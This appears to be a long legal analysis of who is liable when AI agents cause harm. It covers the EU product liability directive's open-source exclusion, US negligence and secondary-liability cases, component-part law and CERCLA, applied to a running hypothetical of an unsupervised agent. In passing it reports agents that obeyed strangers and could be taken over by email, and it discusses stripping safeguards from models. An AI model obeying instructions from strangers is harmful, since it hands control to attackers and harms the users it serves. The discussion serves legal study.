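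Releasing software for free is not enough to qualify for the exclusion, because the directive covers products that a business gives away in the course of its work. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), who is about to release his first app in Austria, would not count on the exclusion for a free tool offered on a company's website. That seems right. Steinberger's original hobby project easily fits the exclusion. The foundation probably does too, since sponsorship is not a price for the software. But if OpenAI built OpenClaw into a paid product, OpenAI would be that product's manufacturer.

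Victims of a defect in free code can sue the company that put the code into a commercial product, but under the directive they cannot sue the volunteer who wrote it. If the fire in G's case came from a flaw in B's scaffold, G would owe the family 600,000 euros and could recover nothing from B under the directive. If B were a company selling the scaffold, G could normally recover from B. The directive lets G waive that right by contract if B is a small firm (fewer than 50 staff), but even then the family could sue B directly.

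Putting the risk on G is sensible. G has revenue, can buy insurance, and chose this scaffold for this use. It can read the code before selling anything and pay somebody to repair it. But G may be a start-up with little more money than B.

Modifying someone else's product can also turn a person into a manufacturer. This happens when the change is substantial, the original maker did not control it, and the modifier then supplies the product commercially or puts it into commercial use. Where product safety rules set no test of their own, a change is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

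- it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee;
- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part the change did not affect. Januschewsky concludes that anyone who forks an open-source project, rebuilds it and sells it to customers should expect to count as its manufacturer. Oddly, under the first condition, stripping the safeguards out of an AI model may not count as a substantial modification if A's risk assessment predicted that people would do it. Somebody who sold the stripped model under their own name would still be a manufacturer for that reason.

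### Member states are running late

A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve had drafts, seven had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Austria published a draft in October, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

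If a country misses the deadline, victims there will generally have to rely on the old national law, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. The delay should not change what the exclusion for volunteers covers, since member states may not make their rules stricter or looser than the directive except where it allows them to. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German law keeps the exclusion. National negligence law still applies, so a careless volunteer could face a claim.

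The European Union may still add more AI liability rules. The Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that EU lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

### Sellers and careless people in the United States

American strict product liability applies only to people in the business of selling or distributing the kind of product that did the harm. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* gives the example of someone who, on one occasion, sells a neighbor a jar of jam and is not strictly liable if it makes the neighbor ill. A business that hands out free samples can be strictly liable, so in America too the commercial setting matters rather than the price. B would therefore not be covered even if courts agreed that software is a product. If they did agree, G would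 be covered, and would be liable for a defective part it had built into its product.

Under negligence law, a person whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes others reasonable care, whether or not any money changes hands. Courts have rarely had to apply this rule to volunteers who publish code. The closest precedent may be *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating a poisonous mushroom. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. B could argue that published code is likewise only information. But a scaffold carries out commands on a computer, whereas a reader has to decide to pick a mushroom, and the same court suggested that software that fails to work as intended might count as a product.

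I think B is most at risk of liability for a flaw that B knew about and did nothing about. Some agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues obeyed strangers. If users had told B that anybody who emailed the agent could take control of it, and B had neither fixed the problem nor warned people, a jury might find B careless. A claim that publishing a scaffold is itself careless would be much weaker, because so many other scaffolds are available.

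Open-source licenses are meant to prevent such suits. OpenClaw Launchpad lists OpenClaw under the MIT license, which supplies the software "as is" and disclaims its authors' liability in both contract and tort. The license may well stop E from suing B, although many states will not enforce such terms in cases of gross negligence. It does not bind E's victims, who never agreed to it. In the EU, a manufacturer cannot limit its liability to injured people by contract.

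The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 gives some volunteers more protection than a license does. It shields unpaid volunteers of nonprofit organizations from liability for ordinary negligence, but not for gross negligence or deliberate harm. It does not protect the organization itself or somebody who works alone. An unpaid contributor to a nonprofit foundation might therefore have a defense that Steinberger lacked when OpenClaw was his own project.

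The table applies these rules to OpenClaw, taking the models and rented machines from the study by Shapira and colleagues.

| Role | Who | EU directive | US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the scaffold | Steinberger, as a hobby | Outside | Negligence only |
| Looks after it now | Foundation with OpenAI as sponsor | Outside, unless it supplies the software commercially | Negligence |
| Extended it | Authors of ClawHub skills | Inside if they sell them | Negligence; perhaps strict liability for regular sellers |
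| Supplied a model | Anthropic; Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K2.5 | Anthropic inside; Moonshot might claim the exclusion for its downloadable version | Negligence; strict liability if a model is a product |
| Rented out machines | Fly.io | Probably outside, as a general service | Negligence |
| Sells a product built on it | ai.com, if it delivers what it advertised | Inside | Strict liability if software is a product |
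| Runs it at home | Any user | Outside | Negligence |

Moonshot's position is uncertain. It is a business, so even a free release may be part of its commercial activity. The exclusion also requires the source code to be open, and people disagree about whether a file of trained parameters is equivalent to source code.

### The volunteer under the 2026 model bills

The Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm bill exempts both B and E. One reason, stated in its findings, is that catastrophes can be too large for any "deployer, or downstream provider" to absorb or insure.

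The institute's product liability bill probably doesn't cover B either, but it has no general exemption for volunteers, so a hobbyist who runs a defective frontier model at home can be liable as a deployer. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's own finding that deployers have limited ability to test the underlying model (Tsalidis, 2026). Under the European directive, a home user is liable only if the use is commercial. An exception for personal, non-commercial use would bring the American bill into line with the directive, and victims would lose very little.

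### Should giving something away bring an exemption?

Open-source developers fear that liability would stop people from publishing. In 2023 the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind the programming language, warned that drafts of the EU's liability and cybersecurity laws could make it financially liable for any product containing Python code, though it earned nothing from those products. If volunteers took their code down to avoid that risk, users would lose their free repairs, and the people most willing to keep publishing would be those who are anonymous or have nothing to lose.

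However, an exemption may encourage the riskiest kind of release. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute wanted European liability rules to cover non-commercial open-source AI as well. Arnold (2023) told US senators, on behalf of the Legal Priorities Project, that exempting released weights would reward developers for releasing them. For example, if A were exempt and C were not, the law would favor the company that has given up control over how people use its model.

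The Legal Priorities Project, now the Institute for Law & AI, also asked Congress to establish joint and several liability for harm involving AI systems and to clarify that they are products. In June 2024, the Future of Life Institute (2024) made recommendations to the Senate that were milder than its European plan. They would have made developers responsible for taking all reasonable measures to prevent others from retraining their models for illegal purposes, and for the harm if they failed to. That is a fault standard, so a volunteer who had taken those measures would owe nothing.

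The case for an exemption is strongest for scaffolds, because a crude substitute would do nearly as well as B's scaffold, while the loss to ordinary programmers would be real. The case against is strongest for the weights of very capable models, which few volunteers could afford to train. A legislature could exempt all free scaffolds but exempt free models only below some level of capability. The European exclusion depends on whether the supply is commercial, not on how dangerous the software is.

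The hardest case for such a rule is a volunteer who downloads a capable model, removes its safeguards and publishes the result. This costs far less than training the model, and it makes a dangerous ability available to people who could not have removed the safeguards themselves. An exemption for scaffold authors should not cover such releases.

### What B and E would owe

If this happened in Europe, the directive would not cover B, nor would it cover E as long as E used the system only for private purposes. If E used it to run an online shop, E's first use could count as putting a product into service commercially. E would then be liable as a manufacturer without having sold the system, because the directive covers people who make a product for their own use. The victims would still collect only $50,000 from E.

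They would do better to look for a defect in C's planner, which C sells commercially, or to argue that A's free release was part of A's business. Even then, the directive would cover only part of the loss. If $1.5 billion of the $2 billion were damage to factories and offices, A or C could owe at most $500 million under the directive. To recover the rest, the businesses would have to prove fault under national law.

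In the United States, the victims could sue both B and E for negligence. The claim against E is strong because E switched off the approval steps. The claim against B would need more than publication, such as a known flaw that B ignored and that contributed to the loss. In a state that keeps full joint and several liability, B could then owe the entire $2 billion even if the jury assigned B 5% of the blame. B could not pay it, but might lose a house and savings. Suing B would make sense for the victims mainly if someone richer backed the project. A company thinking of sponsoring a free scaffold therefore has a reason to give money but stay out of decisions about the code, even though its engineers might be best able to make the scaffold safer.

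## What a supplier of a general-purpose tool must know or intend

A company that sponsors a free scaffold but stays out of decisions about the code also learns less about how people misuse it. Whether that ignorance protects the company depends on the claim. In a negligence suit, victims can argue that it should have known about the misuse. Secondary liability, which makes someone pay for helping or inducing another person's wrong, usually requires much more. Suppliers have won four of the five leading US Supreme Court cases about customers misusing their products or services.

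### Video recorders and file sharing

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the film studios Universal and Disney sued Sony because owners of its Betamax, an early home video recorder, were taping their programs from television. The studios asked for damages and a ban on making and selling the machines, but sought nothing from the owners. According to the opinion on Justia, surveys by both sides found that most owners mainly recorded programs to watch once, later. Many broadcasters did not object to home taping. Officials from the main sports leagues testified that they had no objection, as did Fred Rogers, the host of a popular children's program.

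The Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable for buyers' infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The test came from patent law, which lets a company sell an ordinary product with many uses even though some buyers will use it to infringe a patent. Sony could expect some customers to break the law, but its only contact with them was when they bought the equipment. The studios' failure to prove that home taping harmed them also helped Sony, as did the majority's preference for letting Congress adapt copyright to new technology.

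Two decades later, Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. An earlier service, Napster, had kept a central index of the songs its users offered. A federal appeals court decided that Napster was probably liable, partly because it could have found infringing files in the index and blocked them. The newer programs had no central index, so the two companies could not see who copied what, and the same court found them not liable for that reason.

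In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. Under its inducement rule, anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright", and shows this aim by words or active steps, is liable for the resulting infringement, whatever lawful uses the device has. The opinion quotes StreamCast's internal papers, in which one executive planned to capture Napster's 32 million users if a court shut Napster down, and the chief technology officer said the aim was to "get in trouble with the law and get sued".

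The Court drew on three kinds of evidence. Both companies had tried to attract former Napster users, neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both earned more from advertising as people used the software more, mostly to infringe. The Court added that neither the failure to filter nor the advertising income would have been enough without other evidence of intent.

### Terrorists, gun dealers and music pirates

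*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of a victim sued Twitter and other social media companies under a 2016 statute that covers anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and did too little to remove it.

The Court unanimously dismissed the claim. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* quotes the Court's definition of aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". To be liable, the companies had to have helped with the attack itself. Their knowledge that ISIS was among their billions of users was too general, and their recommendation software treated ISIS posts like everybody else's. Holding a company liable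 for merely failing to act would have required much stronger evidence of both help and knowledge. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that different facts might lead to a different result.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued seven American gunmakers over weapons that dealers had sold illegally to drug traffickers. The 2005 law that protects gunmakers has an exception for companies that knowingly break gun sales laws, so Mexico argued that the manufacturers had aided and abetted the dealers. The Court unanimously disagreed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reprints much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. She accepted that some dealers supplied traffickers, that the manufacturers knew it, and that they could have done more to identify those dealers. But Mexico had not named the dealers. The manufacturers sold to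 independent distributors rather than to dealers, and Mexico itself alleged that they treated honest and dishonest dealers alike. Making guns with Spanish names or a military look did not prove intent either, because many law-abiding people buy them.

Kagan contrasted this with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which the Court upheld a mail-order pharmacy's conviction for helping a small-town doctor distribute morphine illegally. The pharmacy sold the doctor at least 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed. It gave him special discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more, although federal officials had warned that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier.

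*Cox v. Sony* (2026) concerned a supplier that knew which customers were misusing its service. Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* recounts the facts. In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about accounts that were apparently sharing music illegally. Cox had a policy of 13 escalating steps that began with polite warnings. Over the two years it cut off 32 customers for repeated infringement, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the infringement.

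The Supreme Court reversed on March 25, 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. The copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service "tailored to that infringement", meaning one with no substantial lawful use. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* reports that Cox did neither and so was not contributorily liable.

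Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had needlessly ruled out other grounds for liability. She would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent if a supplier goes ahead knowing that harm is substantially certain. Cox did not know enough for that, because a notice identified only a connection, and the person sharing music might have been anyone in the house or a neighbor with the password. Some connections served whole hospitals or university residences.

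Ochoa argues that the majority overlooked the difference between a product and a service. Sony had no continuing relationship with customers after selling them a recorder, whereas Cox dealt with its customers every month and could cut them off. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, defend the result. They concede that under the majority's rule Cox would not be liable even if a customer announced a plan to pirate music, but say the same is true of the power company and of a shop that sells network cables. They think the ruling leaves more doubt about the liability of platforms that store users' files and receive notice of specific illegal ones.

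### The shared rule and its limits

A supplier that offers a product with real lawful uses to everyone on the same terms does not share liability for a customer's wrong merely because it knows that some customers will misuse the product. Failing to prevent the misuse is rarely enough either. The supplier is liable only if it promotes the wrong, gives the wrongdoer special help, or sells something with hardly any lawful use. After *Cox*, special help may no longer be enough by itself in copyright cases, though it still counts under aiding-and-abetting laws.

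Three of these rulings interpret copyright law, one interprets a terrorism statute, and one interprets a law that Congress passed to protect gunmakers. A legislature could write a different standard for AI, and trademark law already has one that is stricter on suppliers. In *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), the Supreme Court said that a manufacturer is responsible if it keeps supplying someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. Ochoa expects defendants to use *Cox* to attack that standard.

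The rulings also do not cover a supplier's own carelessness, which falls under other law. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that Mexico relied on aiding and abetting because the gun statute blocks ordinary negligence claims. No such statute protects A or C, so E's victims could sue them for negligence without showing that either wanted harm to happen. Makers of component parts also have their own duties under product law.

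Secondary liability also requires that someone else committed a wrong. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the software, and the user's harmless request is poor evidence that they knew about the copying. Suing the developer is harder still, since it can point to the product's many lawful uses. The article came out three weeks before *Cox*, which strengthened the developer's position because even specific knowledge is now not enough for secondary liability in copyright.

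### What would show intent in E's case

In the running case, E gave the system an ordinary goal and was careless with it. The table instead assumes that E used the system to defraud people, so that there was a deliberate wrong the suppliers could have assisted. It applies the reasoning of the five cases, and of *Direct Sales*, to facts that might come out in court.

| Fact | Does it show culpable intent? | Closest case |
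|---|---|---|
| A knows that many people who download its model build agents with it | No | *Sony* |
| D rents computers to everyone on the same terms and knows that some customers are criminals | No | *Taamneh*, *Smith & Wesson* |
| C could detect fraud by its customers but has never tried | Not without other evidence | *Grokster* |
| C keeps serving E after repeated complaints about E's account | No for the *Cox* majority; possibly for Sotomayor | *Cox* |
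| C learns that E is defrauding people, then gives E a discount and technical help | Yes | *Direct Sales* |
| B adds a feature that has no use except to hide an agent's break-ins | Yes | *Sony*, *Grokster* |

Marketing for unsupervised use is harder to judge. Suppose C advertises its planner with the slogan "never approve anything again". The companies in *Grokster* promoted an illegal use, but running an AI agent without supervision is generally lawful. The slogan would be good evidence that C was careless, but weak evidence that C wanted anybody defrauded. It would be much stronger evidence of intent if a statute required human approval for such systems, because C would then be urging customers to break the law. A licensing law like the one Aguirre proposes would therefore also make inducement easier to prove.

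A switch that turns off approval steps is useful to a programmer testing an agent on a machine that holds nothing valuable, so *Sony* would probably protect B for including it. If B's instructions explained how to use the switch to get past a bank's fraud checks, a court could still treat the instructions as inducement.

C has less in common with Cox than D does. Cox carried data, whereas C's planner reads E's requests and writes the steps that E's system follows. In *Taamneh* the Court noted that nobody had accused the companies of advising ISIS, and a planner gives advice. C would answer that its software produced the plan automatically, without any employee seeing it, much as the platforms' software recommended posts. This is a good answer to secondary liability as long as courts look for intent in people, but it would fail if they adopted Ayres and Balkin's presumption about what software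 intends.

### How a knowledge test can reward not looking

If suppliers are liable only for what they know, they have a reason to learn less about their customers. Suppose 100 of C's customers each year run dangerous unsupervised systems, and each system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $2 billion loss. The expected harm is $200 million a year. For $1 million, C could monitor its customers and stop 95 of these systems. Its staff would notice the other five but wrongly let them continue, leaving $10 million of expected harm. The table shows what C would expect to pay each year under four rules, assuming it could pay any judgment in full.

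| Rule | C does not monitor | C monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only if it intended the harm | Nothing | $1 million |
| Liable only if it knew of the danger | Nothing | $11 million |
| Liable if it was careless | $190 million | $1 million, or $11 million if staff were careless about the five |
| Strictly liable | $200 million | $11 million |

The knowledge rule gives the worst result, since C would pay $11 million for preventing $190 million of harm. An intent rule like the one in *Cox* doesn't penalize C for what it learns, but it also gives C little reason to monitor. Sotomayor objected that internet providers now face no realistic prospect of liability, regardless of what they know about their users or whether they act on it. Cox's warnings and suspensions helped show that it had not encouraged piracy, though, so having such a policy still has some benefit.

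Negligence works almost as well as strict liability in this example, because a precaution that costs $1 million and prevents $190 million of harm is plainly reasonable. The remaining $10 million of harm would have happened even with monitoring, so C's carelessness did not cause it. But negligence works here only if a court decides that C had a duty to monitor its customers. American courts are often reluctant to make one person responsible for controlling another, and without that duty C would again save money by not monitoring.

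File-sharing companies responded to the knowledge test by limiting what they knew about infringement. After Napster's index exposed it to liability, its successors distributed software without a central index. StreamCast turned down another company's offer to help monitor infringement and blocked the internet addresses of organizations it thought were monitoring its network. Grokster's founder said he often had not fully read emails in which users asked for help with copyrighted films. The Supreme Court found evidence of the companies' intent in their marketing and internal papers, so a company that distributed the same software without leaving such evidence might have won.

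The doctrine of willful blindness gives courts a partial answer to what a supplier must know. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court treated the company as if it had known of the patent. Ochoa explains that the doctrine applies only if the defendant believed that a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough.

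C would probably be willfully blind if it received a credible report about E's account and told staff to delete the logs unread. It probably would not be if it had never built a monitoring system, because it would have taken no deliberate step to avoid learning a particular fact. A company can therefore escape the doctrine by arranging from the beginning to learn nothing. Even where the doctrine applies, it only substitutes for knowledge, so it adds little in copyright cases, where knowledge is no longer enough.

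### What it costs to drop the question

Supporters of strict liability reply that liability should not depend on what a supplier knew. Under Aguirre's rule, if E's system qualified as dangerous and A and C counted as its creators, the victims would not need to find a slogan or a warning in anyone's emails to prove intent or knowledge. Ignorance would not reduce what C owed, and in the example, monitoring would save C $189 million a year.

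The drawback is that suppliers would also pay for misuse they could not reasonably have prevented. C would still expect to pay $10 million a year in damages after monitoring its customers. D would be worse off if the rule covered it, because a firm that rents out computers usually cannot tell a dangerous agent from an online shop without inspecting what its customers run. Either firm might respond by reading more of its customers' private work or refusing anyone who looked risky. The record companies' theory in *Cox* had a similar drawback. A provider afraid of being sued might have cut off a whole household, or a small internet company with thousands of users, because of one person's downloads.

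Strict liability could also keep useful products off the market. If Sony had owed damages for every unlawful tape, it might have withdrawn the Betamax, including from people who used it lawfully. In *Grokster*, Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, defended a clear rule protecting technology and warned against making inventors "in the garage, the dorm room" guess how a court would later weigh good uses against bad ones. That concern counts against negligence more than against strict liability. Under a strict rule with a definite threshold, a developer would at least know in advance whether it was covered, though not how much it might owe.

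The weight these costs deserve depends on the harm. Sony won partly because the studios could not show that home taping had hurt them, while E's system has caused $2 billion of damage. That difference is a good reason not to apply the *Sony* rule unchanged to models that can contribute to a loss of that size, but a much weaker reason to make every seller of ordinary software strictly liable.

A legislature that wanted a middle course could adopt the trademark standard, "knows or has reason to know", and require companies like C to monitor for specified dangers. Copyright's safe harbor already limits the liability of some online services that act on notices of infringement. The new rule would do little about A, whose contact with its users ends when they download the model, just as Sony's ended at the sale. A's best chance to find dangers is before release, by connecting the model to a scaffold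 and testing what it does.

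## Makers of component parts in US product and environmental law

Testing the model before release would also help A under product law, where the condition of a part matters more than what its supplier knew or intended. Courts have long dealt with accidents in which one company made the part and another designed the machine. Their rules and the federal law on hazardous waste come closest in the United States to imposing liability for supplying a component.

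### The component-part rule

Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1997) sets out the usual rule. A business that sells or distributes a component is liable for harm done by the finished product in either of these cases:

- the component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm;
- the supplier "substantially participates" in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

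In 1996 McArthur Davis was working on a line of metal presses at a Sharp microwave-oven factory in Memphis. While he was reaching into the last press to remove scrap, a colleague restarted the line and the press crushed his hand. Komatsu had made the presses, each of which had a "light curtain", an infrared beam that stops the line when anything breaks it. But another company had laid out the line to Sharp's specifications with a robot in the path of the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that light curtain off. Davis's own expert criticized the line but not the press.

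A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, and the appeals court then asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether state law contained a component-part rule. In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Tennessee court adopted section 5 and found that every court presented with the question had accepted the doctrine. Much like the approval steps that E switched off, the light curtain worked until somebody designed a system that could run only without it.

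Under the official comments on section 5, a supplier participates substantially if it designs a part specifically for the finished product, helps to change the product so that the part fits, or plays a large role in choosing which part to use. Building a part to the buyer's specifications, giving technical advice about it, or knowing the buyer's plans is not enough. The Tennessee judges cited a 1978 case in which a furnace maker knew how a foundry meant to install its furnace. The installation left an open pit, and a worker fell in. The furnace maker was not liable because it had not designed the installation.

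The judges' main reason is the cost of making suppliers answer for every product containing their parts. Suppliers would need experts to check machines they had no role in designing, when the assembler is already responsible for doing that. This reasoning assumes that the assembler is the expert, but in AI the supplier often has more expertise. Reed and colleagues observe that the firms adapting a model for a particular use are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, and E is an amateur. Botero Arcila (2025), in *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, applies the law on component suppliers to AI and would have courts consider each party's relative expertise, its part in the outcome, and whether it should have foreseen the specific use. Expertise would count against A, while the other two factors would mostly count in its favor.

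### Warning the people who use the finished product

A component can also be defective because it came without a warning, but two related defenses limit the duty to warn. A bulk supplier, such as a company that sells a chemical by the tank car, may often rely on its buyer to pass the warning on, because it cannot itself warn everyone who will handle the goods the buyer makes. A supplier also need not warn a buyer about a danger the buyer already understands.

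California's Supreme Court combined the two defenses in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about raw asbestos. To use the combined defense, a supplier must either warn its buyer or sell to one that it knows is, or should be, aware of the danger, and it must reasonably rely on that buyer to warn others. California's jury instruction on component parts (*CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, on Justia) quotes the same decision. C could probably rely on a large bank with its own AI staff, but warning E directly would be safer.

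*Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019) concerned a danger that came from another manufacturer's part. Five companies had made pumps, turbines and other equipment for Navy ships. The equipment needed asbestos to work, but the companies often delivered it without any ("bare metal"), and the Navy added the asbestos later. Two veterans developed cancer and died. The asbestos makers had gone bankrupt and the families apparently believed the Navy was immune from suit, so they sued the equipment makers for failing to warn.

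The US Supreme Court rejected the view that a manufacturer must warn about any part that a buyer might foreseeably add. It also rejected the manufacturers' claim that they never had to warn about parts they had not supplied. By six votes to three, it held that a manufacturer must warn if all of the following are true:

- its product requires the added part;
- it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use;
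- it has no reason to believe that users will realize the danger.

A product requires a part if the product would be useless without it, or if the manufacturer tells buyers to add it. The ruling covers only maritime law, which gives sailors special protection, and other courts need not follow it.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, preferred the traditional rule that suppliers must warn only about their own products. He asked whether a seller of hot dog buns would now have to warn about processed meat. He also suspected that the majority had turned to the equipment makers because nobody else could pay. The same suspicion would arise in any suit brought against A because E had only $50,000.

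The case fits B better than A. A scaffold is useless without a model, just as a bare-metal turbine is useless without its insulation, but A's model can write text without a scaffold. The rule would apply to A more easily if A had trained the model mainly to operate tools, or told users to connect it to a scaffold. But a warning would cost A very little and do little for the victims. A sailor who read about asbestos could have worn a mask, but the strangers whom E's system harmed would never have seen a notice on A's download page, and E, who removed the approval steps on purpose, might have ignored it.

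### Hazardous waste and the seller who knew

The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA) is much tougher on everyone connected with a polluted site. The government can clean up the site and recover the cost from four groups: the present owners and operators, those who owned or operated the site when the pollution happened, those who arranged for disposal of the waste, and transporters who chose the site. These parties are liable even if they took care. If several of them cause a single harm, each owes the full cost unless it can prove a reasonable basis for dividing it, so liability is not joint in every case.

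*Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009) concerned Brown & Bryant, a farm-chemicals business in Arvin, California, that spilled pesticides there for 28 years and was insolvent by 1989. Federal and state agencies had spent more than $8 million on the site by 1998. They sued two railroads, which had leased Brown & Bryant part of the land, and Shell, which had sold it a pesticide. The appeals court held all three companies liable for the entire cost.

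The Supreme Court reversed, with only Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissenting. It held that Shell had not "arranged" for disposal, because arranging requires an intention to get rid of something and Shell was selling a useful product. Knowing that deliveries regularly led to spills was not enough to make Shell an arranger, and Shell had tried to reduce the spills with safety manuals, discounts for distributors who improved their equipment, and compulsory inspections. Ginsburg replied that, besides knowing about the spills, Shell had stopped shipping in drums because bulk deliveries were cheaper for it, required Brown & Bryant to install storage tanks, and specified the equipment for moving the chemical into them.

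The railroads were liable as landowners, but only for 9% of the cost. The trial judge had started from three figures:

- the railroads owned 19% of the site's area;
- they had leased it for 45% of the time the business operated;
- the two chemicals that mattered on their land accounted for about two-thirds of the pollution needing cleanup.

Multiplying these gives about 6%, which the judge raised to 9% to allow for error. That share of the $8 million was $720,000, which left the agencies with more than $7 million that they could not recover from anyone. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Endorses Apportionment of Liability and Clarifies Arranger Liability* (2009) described the ruling as a stark shift away from joint and several liability, though some appeals courts have since refused to divide the cost at other sites.

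A statute that copied CERCLA's classes of liable parties for AI would probably make D liable, though D can do least to make the system safe. The railroads had to pay because they had rented land to a polluter, and D rents computers to E. A and C could argue, as Shell did, that they had sold a useful product and never meant anyone to misuse it. A legislature that wanted to hold model suppliers liable would have to name them in the statute.

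Dividing the loss would also be harder than it was at Arvin. Each harmful step that E's system took needed both a plan from C's model and an action from A's. A court could count the tokens each model produced, as the trial judge measured acres and years, but those counts would reflect how much E used each model rather than how much harm each model did. A and C would therefore struggle to prove a reasonable basis for division, and either could owe the full $2 billion if the statute covered them.

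### The chemical in the rail car

Without a statute like CERCLA, judges have been reluctant to hold a seller strictly liable for a dangerous substance after it leaves the seller's hands. In January 1979, American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and highly toxic chemical, into a leased tank car in Louisiana. The car leaked at a rail yard outside Chicago, and about 3,000 people had to leave their homes. The small switching railroad that owned the yard spent almost $1 million on the cleanup and sued Cyanamid. The trial court held Cyanamid strictly liable because shipping the chemical through a residential area was abnormally dangerous.

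Judge Richard Posner reversed that ruling in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1990) and sent the case back for the railroad to prove negligence. He reasoned that strict liability is for accidents that care cannot prevent. His example was a balloonist who came down in a New York vegetable garden in the early nineteenth century, when nobody knew how to control a balloon. Acrylonitrile does not corrode tank cars, so a leak means somebody was careless, which negligence law can deal with. Posner also doubted that shippers would "become students of railroading" to find the safest route for their goods.

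The two parts of this reasoning lead to different results for AI. If Weil is right that nobody knows how to make highly capable AI safe, E's system is more like the balloon than the tank car, and strict liability suits whoever runs it. But A is in the shipper's position, since it doesn't choose what E connects to the model or where E lets it act. C is more involved than an ordinary shipper, because its planner keeps issuing instructions while the system runs. Posner conceded that Cyanamid had also done more than most shippers by leasing, maintaining and loading the car. He gave this no weight because neither the railroad nor the trial court had relied on it, so a supplier that keeps more control could still be held strictly liable.

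Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, agrees with the outcome but thinks the case had an easier answer. The railroad was in the business of moving such chemicals, was linked to Cyanamid by a chain of contracts, and had arguably accepted the risk. That argument would not help A against E's victims, who had no contract with anyone and no part in running the system.

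### Where selling a part becomes designing the system

Suppliers in these cases generally escaped liability for the finished system when they sold a sound product and left the design to others, even if they knew of the danger. A supplier's risk of liability grows as it takes a greater part in design decisions. The table applies section 5 to A, C and D, assuming that courts treat software as a product. It includes the bank from the earlier example, which had its own AI system.

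| What the supplier does | Likely result under section 5 |
|---|---|
| A publishes its model for anyone to download | Liable only if the model itself is defective |
| C sells access to its planner on standard terms | Liable only if the planner itself is defective |
| C's support staff answer technical questions | No extra liability for advice alone |
| C sells a toolkit for building agents around its planner | Liable for defects in the toolkit; participation in the customer's design is doubtful |
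| C's engineers design the bank's system with it | Liable if the design is defective, even if the planner is sound |
| D rents out standard machines | Liable only if the machines are defective |

Custom integration is the clearest case. Suppose the bank pays C $3 million to build its system, and C's engineers agree to let it make payments without approval. If that design causes a $2 billion loss and a court finds it defective, C could owe the full amount in a state with joint and several liability, even though its planner worked as the engineers intended. C could reduce this risk by insisting on approval steps, because section 5 makes a supplier liable for helping with integration only if the finished product is defective. C could also refuse such work, but the bank would then design the system with less expertise.

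Agent toolkits are harder to classify. Model companies increasingly supply the parts around the model as well. *Acting with AI* mentions Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools and data. A company that publishes a general toolkit doesn't know what each customer will build, so it resembles the furnace maker. But its default settings determine how most of those systems will behave. If C's toolkit let agents make payments without approval unless the user changed a setting, victims could call the toolkit itself defective without having to prove that C had helped design anything. If approval was the default and E turned it off, C would be in Komatsu's position.

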